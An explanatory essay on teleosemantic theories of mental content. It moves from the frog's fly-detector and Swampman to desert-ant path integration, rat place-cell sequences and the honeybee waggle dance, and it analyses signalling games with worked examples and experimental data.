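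Millikan and Neander each have a rule for choosing which link in this chain the signal represents, and others have proposed different answers. Nicholas Agar combines their answers, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving food". Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which gives a content close to "fly". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that the existing solutions fail and develops a version of teleosemantics in which content depends on what explains a mechanism's success, which also gives "fly".

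The choice matters because it changes which signals are false.

| Content of the signal | Fly | Edible beetle | Lead pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | True | True | False | False |
| Something small, dark and moving | True | True | True | False |
| A fly | True | False | False | False |

Bergman (2021) argues that the frog's signal may have no single content, much as there may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else. This would explain why philosophers have never agreed on what the signal represents. Bergman thinks that human beliefs need not be indeterminate in the same way.

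Millikan returned to the case in *Teleosemantics and the frogs* (2024). In the abstract, she complains that an "outsize literature" has grown out of the assumption that teleosemantics must give the frog's signal a determinate content, and that confusions in this literature have left a distorted and simplistic picture of her position. She still rejects the "small dark thing" reading, because she thinks it relies on the wrong kind of explanation. A frog that catches something small and dark has probably caught a fly, but only the food in the fly nourishes the frog. This is a good reply to Fodor, since it holds even in a pond where everything small and dark is food and all the food is small and dark. It has less force against Neander, who can reply that the frog's response is triggered only by the thing's being small and dark.

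### Bacteria and a bar magnet

A much simpler organism gave Dretske second thoughts about his own theory. Certain ocean bacteria can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it reaches the oxygen-free sediment at the bottom. If someone holds a bar magnet in the right place, the bacterium follows the magnet's field instead and swims up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it.

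In 1986 Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and a bacterium misdirected by a bar magnet seemed to be an example. But if the function of its magnetosomes is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly, since the magnet really has changed the field. They are in error only if their function is to indicate the oxygen-free sediment. Even if the bacterium could also find the bottom by sensing dim light, its state might mean "magnetic north or less light" rather than oxygen-free sediment.

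For Millikan, the signal represents water without oxygen because that is what the swimming mechanism needs, so the bar magnet causes an error. Neander's theory is about perception, and she could decline to apply it here. If we do apply it, the signal can't represent the absence of oxygen, because oxygen has no effect on a magnetosome. It may still represent the Earth's magnetic field, if responding to the nearby field was a means of responding to the Earth's. The bar magnet would then cause a false signal, but for a different reason from Millikan's.

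The two readings would differ if the bacterium were moved to the southern hemisphere. The Earth's magnetic field there slopes upwards towards the north, so the bacterium would swim up and die even though its magnetosomes were correctly aligned with the field. Millikan would call this misrepresentation, but on the Neander-style reading the bacterium would represent north correctly.

Dretske's solution was to argue that misrepresentation requires learning new ways to recognise a thing. This excludes bacteria, but also inborn perceptual systems, which surely can misrepresent. He later dropped the requirement for content in general and kept it only for content that explains behaviour.

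Perhaps the bacterium represents nothing. Tyler Burge argues that teleosemantics finds representations in plants and bacteria, where talk of representation adds nothing to a biological explanation. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things represent, and some of its defenders accept this. Schulte instead adds a requirement that Burge favours, that a sensory system must have constancies, and a magnetosome has none. An example of a constancy is the ability to register an object's size as the same from near and far.

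### Contents that do not act on the signal

Neander holds that a sensory state can represent only the kinds of things that can cause it. Millikan has no such rule, so her theory can allow a state to represent something that didn't cause it. Suppose that shortening days put a squirrel into a state that makes it store nuts, and that storing nuts has been useful because winter followed. The coming winter can't have caused this year's state, but the squirrel's storing mechanism does useful work only if winter comes. On Millikan's approach, the state can therefore be about the coming winter.

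This explanation still depends on causation. Earlier winters killed squirrels that had not stored enough food, and this selection explains why the mechanism exists. In teleosemantics, the causal contact occurs in the history of a lineage, which is also where the sunflower's clock got its 24-hour period. An individual can therefore represent something it has never encountered.

Representations of things that made no selective difference to our ancestors are much harder to explain. Unicorns never existed and quarks are everywhere, so neither could have made such a difference. Millikan answers with what she calls derived functions. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings, so if it settles on a seabed unlike any that octopuses have met before, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that seabed. Similarly, an inherited learning mechanism can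 give a person a concept whose function is to identify something new, such as a particular face. Papineau's theory of desire faces a similar objection, since a new desire, such as to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, has no history of selection. He could reply, as he does in a related case about beliefs, that people build new desires from concepts that already have contents. Both replies are reasonable starts, but neither yet explains in detail how people think about abstract things such as democracy.

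### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the particles there coming together, by coincidence, as an exact physical duplicate of him. He presented this "Swampman" as a difficulty for his own view that content depends on a thinker's history. Swampman would go to Davidson's house and talk with his friends as Davidson would. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the standard version of teleosemantics its parts have no functions, its brain states have no content, and it has no beliefs.

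One reply is to accept this. Neander argues that we habitually infer functions from appearances because in nature anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, and that this habit misleads us about Swampman. The reply is harder to defend when it comes to consciousness. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, then Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson would, and it presumably seems to him that something red is there, which looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the present brain. Neander and Papineau hold that a being could be conscious without any genuine intentionality. Either position adds a large commitment about consciousness to a theory meant to explain simple cases like the frog's.

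Tying content to history also makes it harder to say how beliefs explain behavior. If a fire broke out, Swampman would run for the door exactly as Davidson would. If Swampman does so without a belief about the fire, it is less clear what Davidson's belief contributes to his running. Dretske argued that content explains how the trained rat's inner state came to be connected to its movement. The same explanation works for Davidson, whose connections have a history, but nothing similar explains why Swampman runs.

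Millikan and Neander also compare thoughts with water. In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could never have been any, because H₂O is what water is. Likewise, we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts, but if having a thought consists partly in having a certain history, there could not be one. Biology already has kinds that depend on history. An exact copy of a man's daughter, made by chance, would not be his daughter. Everyday intuition about Swampman also has limited authority for philosophers such as Neander and Shea, who, according to *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, use teleosemantics to understand the role of representation in cognitive science. But the comparison with water is imperfect, because being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, whereas Swampman would do everything Davidson does without having Davidson's history.

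Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts but says that this doesn't matter, because teleosemantics, as he understands it, identifies what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of reducing content to something else. If there could be thoughts without any selected functions, having a thought can't simply consist in having states with such functions.

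The remaining option is to change the notion of function. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions as soon as he exists. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival, which relies much less on the past. These accounts make it harder to explain error, which was the main reason for bringing in functions. History determines what a broken part is for, but this is harder to identify from the part's present abilities, since it has lost the relevant one. Fabian Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2024) argues that all such theories face problems because they require certain dispositions in the mechanisms that make or use representations. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly objects to the idea that Swampman's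 thoughts have meaning because we can usefully describe them *as if* something had optimised them to match the world. It argues that this description may be useful but is no longer teleosemantics.

Counting only recent history is a compromise. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled contents, but holds that he would acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. On this view, Swampman could call for help in English on his first morning without meaning anything by it, then come to mean the same sounds after enough successes and failures, even if neither he nor anyone else noticed a change.

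## A desert ant walking home: internal stand-ins put to use

The frog's signal occurs while a fly, or something that looks like one, is in view, but the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* often has to head for a place it can't sense at all. It lives on the flat, nearly bare salt pans of North Africa, where it forages alone for insects that have died in the heat. The search may take it more than a hundred metres from its nest, but once it finds food, it runs almost straight back to the entrance, a tiny hole in the ground.

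The ant seems to find its way home using an inner state that stands in for the position of the nest. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a theory that suits such cases. It holds that inner states get their content from how a system uses them to do something.

### Adding up steps and turns

Biologists call the ant's method path integration. The ant keeps an estimate of its direction and distance from the nest and updates it as it moves. It gets direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance mainly from its own strides. The ant needs to keep only the current estimate, and Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual Navigation in Insects*, stress that it doesn't store the details of its outward path to work out the way home at the end.

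Suppose an ant walks 6 metres north, then 10 metres at 53° east of north, then 7 metres south. A leg of length *s* on a heading *θ*, measured clockwise from north, takes it *s* sin *θ* east and *s* cos *θ* north.

| Leg | Metres east | Metres north | Total east | Total north | Distance from nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 m |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 m |
| 3 | 0 | −7 | 8 | 5 | 9.4 m |

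The home vector is the reverse of the final total. After the ant has walked 23 metres, the nest is 8 metres west and 5 metres south of it, so the ant should run 9.4 metres on a heading 58° west of south.

An ant need not calculate in terms of east and north. Wehner and colleagues give a rule for updating distance and direction themselves. If the ant is at distance *r* from the nest in direction *φ*, and takes a short step Δ*s* in direction *λ*, then

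Δ*r* = Δ*s* cos(*λ* − *φ*) and Δ*φ* = (Δ*s*/*r*) sin(*λ* − *φ*),

with the change in direction in radians. For an ant 10 metres due north of the nest, a step of 0.1 metres to the east leaves the distance almost unchanged and shifts the direction by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°.

Without landmarks to correct its estimate, the ant carries every error forward. A compass error of 5° on the second leg above would put the estimate off by almost 0.9 metres, which is a lot when the target is a small hole. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each leg adds an error of about 0.5 metres in a random direction, the typical total after *n* legs is 0.5√*n* metres, or 1 metre after four legs and 2 metres after sixteen. A fault that stays the same throughout the trip may do no harm, because the ant makes matching errors on the way out and the way back, but one that appears halfway through will send it astray.

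### Running to a nest that isn't there

When someone picks up an ant that is about to go home and releases it on unfamiliar ground, it runs parallel to its original homeward course. As Wehner and colleagues report, it covers the distance that would have brought it home, then starts to search.

In *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006) measured how accurate these runs are. They trained ants to visit feeders 5, 10 or 20 metres south of a nest, caught them at the feeder, and released them on a painted grid about 100 metres away. Each ant made its run and then walked in loops, searching for the nest. The centre of the search was typically 2.0 metres from where the nest would have been after a 5-metre trip, 3.0 metres after a 10-metre trip and 4.3 metres after a 20-metre trip. The straight part of the run ended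 1.3, 2.5 and 2.5 metres from that spot. Ants from the more distant feeders also searched a wider area. The researchers doubt that ants can measure their own uncertainty, but searching more widely after a longer trip has much the same benefit.

An ant may follow its home vector even when this leads it away from the nest. In Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, the researchers caught ants at a feeder 12 metres from the nest, let them run 2 metres in a distant field, and released them half a metre downwind of their own nest. Nests give off a plume of carbon dioxide, which ants normally follow over the last stretch. More than 90 per cent of these ants ignored the plume and walked away, following the remaining 10 metres of their home vector. Among ants that had first run the full 12 metres, 97 per cent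 followed the plume. Ignoring plumes on the way home normally keeps ants out of foreign nests, where the residents attack them. Some ants spent two hours in the sun before their release. The exposure killed fourteen, but 76 per cent of the survivors still ignored their own nest's plume.

### Stilts and stumps

In 2006 a team that included Wehner tested whether ants measure distance by their strides. Ants learned to walk from their nest to a feeder along a 10-metre channel. The researchers caught them at the feeder, lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, and shortened others' by cutting them partway down. They then put the ants in a parallel channel and recorded where each one turned round and began pacing back and forth in search of the nest. Later the researchers returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after the ants had walked to the feeder on their altered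 legs. Each group had 25 ants, and the table gives the median distances.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal, for comparison | 10.20 m | 10.20 m |

If an ant turns round after as many strides as it took on the way out, lengthening its strides halfway through the trip will carry it too far, and shortening them will leave it short. If the change is there for the whole trip, the ant should get home, and it does.

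The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. In separate measurements, ants on stilts took strides only 14 per cent longer than normal, which would have taken them about 11.6 metres. The researchers suggested that the weight of the glue and bristles had slowed the ants and so shortened their strides. Correcting for speed raised the prediction to 14.25 metres, but the correction relied on an assumed running speed, so the experiment supports the stride hypothesis more strongly than it supports any exact formula.

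Ants can also combine what they have learned on different trips. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to visit two feeders 4.1 metres apart, each reached from the nest through its own channel. They then removed the feeder an ant expected and opened a new channel leading past it towards where the other feeder would have been. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the other feeder's side, compared with roughly half of the ants that knew only one feeder. The channel walls hid most of the sky, which distorts the ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants' searches peaked nearer to where this distortion would have placed the other feeder than to its real position.

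Voegeli and colleagues think the ant can take a shortcut like this without a map in its head, though such shortcuts are often taken as proof that an animal has one. In their account, the ant stores a vector from the nest to each feeder and can reach the second feeder by walking until its current vector matches the stored one. It then needs two vectors and a way to compare them.

### Shea's account of use

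Shea begins with what he calls task functions. Roughly, producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across varied conditions and despite obstacles, and if some process has stabilised that behaviour. The process may be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence. Returning to the nest qualifies because ants do it from many distances and directions, and colonies whose foragers got lost would have had less food. An ant that came together by chance, like Swampman, would not yet have this task function.

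The system must also contain states that carry information it can exploit, either because they correlate with something or because the relations among them match relations among other things. Salay's (2021) critique of the theory, *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, quotes Shea's summary: "Correlations turn into content when they are exploited by a system". The correlations that fix content are those that "unmediatedly explain" how the system performs its task functions.

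Many things correlate with the ant's inner state, and the word "unmediatedly" helps determine which of them the state represents. The state correlates with the number of strides the ant has taken, but the number of strides helped earlier ants get home only because it correlated with distance. The correlation with the nest's position explains the ants' success more directly, so the state is about where the nest is. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't require a separate consumer whose needs fix the content. He thinks it would be very hard to identify such consumers in a brain, and looks instead at what the whole system achieves.

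This still leaves some doubt about what the ant's state represents. An ant that wears stilts on both journeys takes fewer strides over the same 10 metres. If its state represents metres, the state understates the distance in both directions, and the two errors cancel. If it represents the distance to the nest in the ant's own strides, there is no error. On either reading, an ant fitted with stilts at the feeder is wrong about where to stop.

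### Why a mere match is too cheap

A single number or direction can carry information just by correlating with something, but a map does so because its marks are arranged like the places they stand for. More generally, let *f* assign a thing in the world to each inner state. There is a structural correspondence if some relation *V* holds between states *a* and *b* exactly when a relation *H* holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). On a map, *V* might be "higher on the page than" and *H* "further north than".

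Such correspondences exist between any two sets of the same size. Three pebbles can be paired with three towns at different latitudes in six ways. Under each pairing, some relation among the pebbles matches "further north than", because we can define a relation by listing the pairs of pebbles that stand in it. Ten nerve cells can be paired with ten places in 3,628,800 ways, and each pairing gives a correspondence. If a correspondence were enough for content, the same cells would represent the places in millions of incompatible ways. The places would also represent the cells, since a correspondence holds in both directions.

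Allowing only physically real relations, such as differences in weight, helps, but three pebbles of increasing weight still match the towns, the ages of three sisters and anything else that comes in an order. Shea therefore requires that the system's later processing be sensitive to the relation among its inner states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task. These requirements exclude the pebbles, and would also exclude a pattern in a brain or artificial neural network that a researcher can read but the system never uses.

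Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction for information in general. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but that information needs much more processing before it can easily guide action. Even information that is relevant and easy to read may have no effect on what the animal does.

### Rats that run ahead of themselves

Shea applies the distinction to place cells, which are nerve cells in the brain's hippocampus. Each place cell fires mainly when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. If the rat's brain used each cell only as a sign of where the rat is, correlation would explain the cell's content. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, so the pattern of activation between cells corresponds to which places are close together. The rat would be using this correspondence if its brain activated a sequence of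 cells to find a route.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for such sequences in four rats. Each rat searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells for liquid chocolate, which it found first in an unpredictable well and then in a "home" well that changed only from day to day. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from up to 250 cells at once. While a rat sat still, the cells sometimes fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of a day, when the rat had not yet travelled from that well to the new home well.

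The sequences matched the rat's future route better than the direction it was facing, so the path they traced was not simply whatever lay in front of it. Grush wanted a thinker to be able to disconnect from its surroundings and run an inner model ahead. These rats at least appear to do so, unlike the super-sunflower.

*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the link with the goal by examining shorter sequences that occur several times a second while a rat is moving. The five rats had to reach a goal by choosing between raised platforms, which often made them move sideways or away from it. The sequences still tended to run towards the remembered goal, and did so more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes. When the researchers changed the goal, the sequences favoured the new one.

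However, a sequence could predict a choice without contributing to it. Interfering with the cells tests this more directly. According to *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, inhibiting the hippocampus while rats waited to set off caused wrong choices, but only in rats trained to rely on the layout of their surroundings rather than on directions relative to their own bodies. This is good evidence that hippocampal activity before a journey can guide it, although the inhibition did not target individual sequences.

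Other findings suggest that many sequences have a different purpose. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, describes a task in which sequences during rest did not match the animal's next choice. They more often represented places that had been rewarding earlier or that the animal had not visited lately. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, most sequences occurred where rats waited after a reward, and very few where they chose a path. One rat had two sequences at the choice point, both running up an arm where it would have received a shock, and it then chose the safe arm. The rat might have been considering the shock arm before rejecting it, but two events are too few to tell.

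*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* models many of these results as the strengthening and reorganising of memories, while allowing that other brain systems might sometimes use the sequences to make decisions. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to an unchanging goal with the hippocampus out of action, so not every new route needs the sequences. These disagreements matter for Shea's theory because, although the correspondence between cells and places is well established, which content it supports depends on what the rat's brain does with it.

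### Covariation, coupling and registration

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), deny that such cases involve content. A state with content must have a condition under which it is accurate, and they argue that covariation never supplies one. Two things covary if changes in one go with changes in the other, as the number of rings in a tree goes with its age. An animal can use such a correlation, but its use doesn't make anything true or false. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses at something, so they can say the ant is directed at its nest. On their view, content appears only with social practices in which people make claims and correct each other.

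Supporters of dynamical explanations try to do without representations. Tim van Gelder's best-known example is the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which slows the engine. The angle of the arms covaries with the engine's speed, but each constantly changes the other, and a few equations for this coupling explain why the speed stays steady. Salay complains that Shea contrasts representational explanations with step-by-step accounts of local causes and barely considers dynamical ones.

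Tyler Burge finds representation in much of perception, including in animals. But in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he argues that scientists often apply the word to something simpler, a state whose function depends on its correlating with some condition. He calls this registering information, and he thinks path integration requires nothing more. In his view, we can explain what the ant does, as we can with bacteria, without calling any of its states accurate or inaccurate.

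### How far decoupling and error answer them

Decoupling is a good reply to the comparison with the governor, because the governor's arms are always in contact with the engine, while the nest isn't acting on an ant that someone has carried to another field. Dynamical models of the ant do exist. Voegeli and colleagues mention ring-shaped networks of nerve cells in which the position of the activity can keep track of a direction. But to explain why that activity brings ants home, we have to say which direction each position matches, so a dynamical explanation of this kind describes how the stand-in works and doesn't replace it.

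Decoupling alone is weak evidence that a state is a stand-in, since a wheel also keeps spinning after a push. The ant's state differs because it is updated with each turn on any route and has several uses. It guides the ant home, and a stored version of it, reversed, later guides the ant back to the food. It also affects whether the ant follows a plume, depending on what the ant is doing. When Spehr and colleagues released ants that had wandered 10 metres from the centre of a search, 70 per cent followed the plume, whereas ants with 10 metres of their run home left mostly ignored it. Because the state can take values for a whole range of places, it also comes close to meeting Haugeland's requirement that a stand-in belong to a general scheme.

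Systematic errors strengthen the case. Wehner and colleagues describe ants that walked to a feeder along two straight channels with a bend between them. When released in the open, the ants missed the true direction of the nest by an angle that depended on the sharpness of the bend and the relative lengths of the channels. A simple approximate formula for calculating the home vector predicted these angles well. The ants were heading for a particular wrong place, which we can identify by working out where the nest would be if their estimate were correct.

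Hutto and Myin could restate each result without mentioning accuracy. They could say that an ant on stilts turns round after a certain number of strides, and that its strides are now longer. That is enough for this experiment, but the hidden sky and the bends would each need a separate explanation. The hypothesis that the ant has an estimate of the nest's position explains all three results, as well as why the same mechanism gets undisturbed ants home. This is a good reason to speak of accuracy and inaccuracy, even if nothing in the ant's head resembles a sentence about where the nest is.

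Burge's objection is harder to answer, because a state that merely registers something can also fail to match it. He also requires perceptual constancies for representation. The home vector has something roughly similar, since many different routes to the same spot produce the same vector. But the ant computes the vector by adding up its own movements, without perceiving the nest, so Burge can still deny that it is a representation. He and Shea agree about nearly everything the ant does. They disagree mainly about whether a stand-in counts as a representation if it can be wrong by a measurable amount and its error explains where the animal goes.

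## The honeybee dance: meaning from coordination between sender and receiver

A desert ant doesn't share its estimate of where things are, but a honeybee that finds good food can dance to show other bees its location, even if they have never been there. Because one animal makes the signal and others use it, biologists can interfere with one side and watch the other. Some philosophers think a signal gets its meaning from the way sender and receiver adjust to each other.

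### Angle and duration

The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out the code in the 1940s. A returning bee runs straight ahead on the comb, waggling her abdomen and buzzing, then circles back and repeats the run. If the run points straight up, the food lies in the compass direction of the sun. If it points 40° to the left of vertical, the food lies 40° to the left of the sun. Longer runs indicate greater distances. According to von Frisch's Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (1973), a run lasts about half a second for food 200 metres away and about four seconds for food 4,500 metres away.

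The sun's compass direction can shift by more than 40° in an hour, so a dance repeated unchanged would soon send bees the wrong way. Von Frisch found that dances for a given feeding place turn during the day by the same angle as the sun, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the food is due south. When the sun is in the south-east, the food is 45° to its right, and the bee dances 45° to the right of vertical. When the sun reaches the south-west, she dances 45° to the left.

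Biology Pages' *Honeybee Communication* describes scouts that stay in the dark hive for a long period and keep shifting the angle of their dance as the unseen sun moves. Like Smith's super-sunflower, these bees track the sun while it is hidden. But they use the sun to keep the dance aligned with the food, which stays in the same place while the angle of the dance changes.

### What the other bees take from it

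A dance could carry all this information without any other bee using it. In the late 1960s Adrian Wenner and his colleagues argued that recruits, the bees that follow a dance and then fly out, find the food by smell alone. In reply, von Frisch turned a hive on its side and screened off the sky, so the dancers had neither gravity nor the sun to guide them. They danced in all directions, and recruits turned up at scented plates on every side of the hive. When he set the hive upright again, recruits soon flew only towards the food, although he had not changed the scents outside.

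In the 1970s, James Gould made recruits misread the dance, as Visscher (2003) recounts in *Dance Language*. Bees that can see a bright lamp in the hive treat it as the sun and measure their angles from it. Gould painted over the dancers' ocelli, three small extra eyes that make a bee sensitive to light, so the dancers kept measuring from the vertical while the unpainted recruits measured from the lamp. The recruits searched mainly where their reading of the dance placed the food, not where it was. In the early 1990s, another team built a robot bee and could shift where recruits searched just by changing its program.

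Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, used radar to track recruits fitted with tiny transponders. Recruits released at the hive flew in roughly the direction the dance indicated. The researchers caught others as they set out and released them elsewhere. These bees flew roughly the course that would have taken them from the hive to the food, and so arrived at a place where no food had ever been, much as displaced ants run to where their nest would be if they had not been moved.

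That result suggests that recruits treat the dance as a flying instruction. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at what displaced recruits do next. The food was 384 metres from the hive, and the researchers released recruits at five other places in territory the bees knew. The recruits first flew roughly the danced course, then began a winding search. During the search, more than half of each group headed for the food's true location, compared with 82 per cent of recruits released at the hive. Two control groups came from a distant hive and didn't know the area; 38 per cent of one group and none of the other headed for the food.

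Wang and colleagues conclude that recruits also locate the food on an inner map. The evidence is good but not decisive. Three of the release sites were east of the food, and the hive was west of it. Some bees that seemed to be heading for the food may therefore have been drifting towards the hive, even though the researchers excluded the final homing flights from the analysis.

The information is also rough. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) caught recruits leaving the hive and made them fly through a two-metre tunnel that pointed up to 30° to one side of the food. When the bees came out, they turned back towards the food. Their headings centred on the correct direction, but some were more than 90° off. Nearly all the dancers also pointed more than 60° away from the food in at least one or two runs.

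The precision of a dance depends partly on its audience. *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that dances became less consistent in both angle and duration when the researchers removed bees from the part of the comb where dancing takes place. The angles also became less consistent when they replaced some of the audience with bees under three days old, which don't follow dances, although the comb was as crowded as before. The dancers seemed to be moving about more in search of followers.

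Many bees that follow a dance do not use its directions. According to the review *In search of behavioral and brain processes involved in honey bee dance*, bees with foraging experience ignore the spatial information in 93 per cent of cases and prefer dancers that carry a food smell they already know.

### Lewis's signalling game

Nobody taught bees that "up" stands for the sun, and "down" would have worked as well. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) offers an explanation of how such arbitrary signals can have meaning. In Lewis's signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the simplest case, both want the act to suit the state.

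In a much simpler, hypothetical case, food is either east or west of the hive, with equal probability. The dancer can buzz or tap, and the recruit can fly east or west. Both benefit if the recruit flies towards the food, and otherwise neither does.

| Dancer's rule | Recruit's rule | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Buzz for east, tap for west | Buzz: fly east. Tap: fly west | 100% |
| Tap for east, buzz for west | Buzz: fly west. Tap: fly east | 100% |
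| Buzz for east, tap for west | Buzz: fly west. Tap: fly east | 0% |
| Always buzz | Always fly east | 50% |

The top two rows are matching codes, and each is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its rule alone. If the dancer in the top row began to buzz for west as well, the recruit would fly east every time and success would fall to 50 per cent. A buzz goes with east because each party's rule is the best response to the other's, not because a buzz is inherently suited to east. In the third row the parties use opposite codes, which is a simplified version of what Gould did to his bees.

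In a matching code, a buzz raises the probability that the food is east from 1/2 to 1, so it carries log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit of information.

### How a code can start

Lewis's account involves people who know the code and expect each other to follow it. Those expectations are already about something, so appealing to them doesn't help explain where meaning comes from. In *Signals* (2010) and earlier work, Brian Skyrms showed that a sender and receiver can arrive at a code by trial and error, without any such expectations.

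Suppose the dancer has two urns, one for each state, and each urn contains one "buzz" ball and one "tap" ball. The recruit has an urn for each signal, containing one "east" ball and one "west" ball. Each party draws a ball from the relevant urn, makes the signal or flies in the direction written on it, and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

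At first they succeed half the time. Say the food is east, the dancer happens to buzz and the recruit happens to fly east. The dancer now buzzes for east with probability 2/3, and the recruit answers a buzz by flying east with probability 2/3. When the food is east, their chance of success is now

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 per cent.

When it is west, their chance has fallen to 5/12, or about 42 per cent, so the average has risen only slightly, to 51.4 per cent. But one lucky trip has also made tapping the better signal for west, because a tap sends the recruit west half the time and a buzz now does so only a third of the time. Successes will therefore tend to strengthen the link between tapping and west. In this smallest game, with equally likely states, the learners are mathematically certain to approach one of the two matching codes in the long run, and chance determines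 which one.

Evolution can do the same. Suppose 51 per cent of a population inherits one matching code and 49 per cent the other, and each animal sometimes sends and sometimes receives. An animal succeeds when it meets a partner with its own code, so animals with the more common code succeed slightly more often. If the number of offspring is proportional to the number of successes, that code's share grows to 58 per cent after three generations and over 99 per cent after seven.

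Even in a game this small, a population may settle into ignoring signals. If the food is east nine times in ten, recruits that always fly east succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the whole population may end up doing that.

With three states, dancers and recruits can settle on signals that only partly distinguish the states. Suppose food can also lie to the north, and dancers have a third signal, a shake. They buzz for both east and north, and use tap and shake interchangeably for west. Recruits answer a buzz by flying east or north at random, and answer the other two signals by flying west. They succeed two times in three. A buzz carries only log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, because it pools two states, while a tap carries 1.58. Reserving taps for north would be better, but dancers and recruits would have to change together. A dancer that changed alone would send recruits west when the food was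 north, and a recruit that changed alone would fly north when the food was west. In simulations that Jeffrey Barrett published in 2006, roughly one run in ten with three equally likely states ended in partial pooling of this kind, and the failures became more common as he added states.

Real bees have many directions to signal and probably did not develop their code by matching unrelated signals to unrelated places. Von Frisch reports that the small Indian honeybee *Apis florea* dances in the open on the flat top of its comb, running at the same angle to the sun as on its flight to the food. He thought this was the older form of the dance. Pointing can improve gradually, since a slightly wrong angle still sends recruits to nearly the right place. Skyrms's models show that meaning *can* arise from arbitrary beginnings, which is what the philosophical question requires, but they do not describe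 how the dance evolved.

### States, acts and what keeps the code going

In the two-state game, a buzz carries one bit about where the food is and one bit about what the recruit will do, so we could translate it as "the food is east" or as "fly east". Skyrms accepts both translations. On his account, a signal's informational content about states is how it changes the probability of each state, and it also has content about acts, which is how it changes the probability of each act.

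A dance can carry different amounts of information about the food and about the recruits' flights. If it narrows the food's direction to one of eight equal sectors, but recruits respond only to which quarter of the compass that direction falls in, the dance carries three bits about the food and two about their flights. If all the bees following a dance are experienced and attend only to its smell, it may carry almost no information about where they will go, but it still seems to be about a place.

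Probabilities alone also make error hard to explain, as they did for Dretske. Hadjitofi and colleagues lined the tunnel to their feeder with a black-and-white pattern. Bees judge distance by how much scenery moves past their eyes, so after flying a few metres through such a tunnel, they dance as if the food were several hundred metres away. If these tunnels became common enough, a long waggle run would be a sign that food is either far away or in a nearby tunnel, and if probabilities alone determined its meaning, the dance would be true in both cases.

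Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao proposed a remedy in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2018). They distinguish a signal's informational content from its functional content, which depends on the states that help keep sender and receiver using the signal as they do. A long waggle run may correlate with distant food, patterned tunnels and a tired dancer. Bees keep making long runs, and flying far in response, because there has often been food at that distance. The functional content is therefore distant food, and a long run prompted by a tunnel is false.

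This resembles Shea's treatment of the ant and Millikan's of the frog, but the stabilising process has to work on both sender and receiver. It also gives a reasonable answer about experienced followers. The code persists because some bees use it, and the dance keeps its content even when no bee on the comb needs directions.

Visscher notes that bees dance for nectar, pollen, water and resin, and that scouts from a swarm dance for possible nest sites, apparently in the same way each time. The content common to the successful uses is that something worth visiting lies at a certain distance and direction. The smell on the dancer, or the colony's lack of a nest, narrows this content further.

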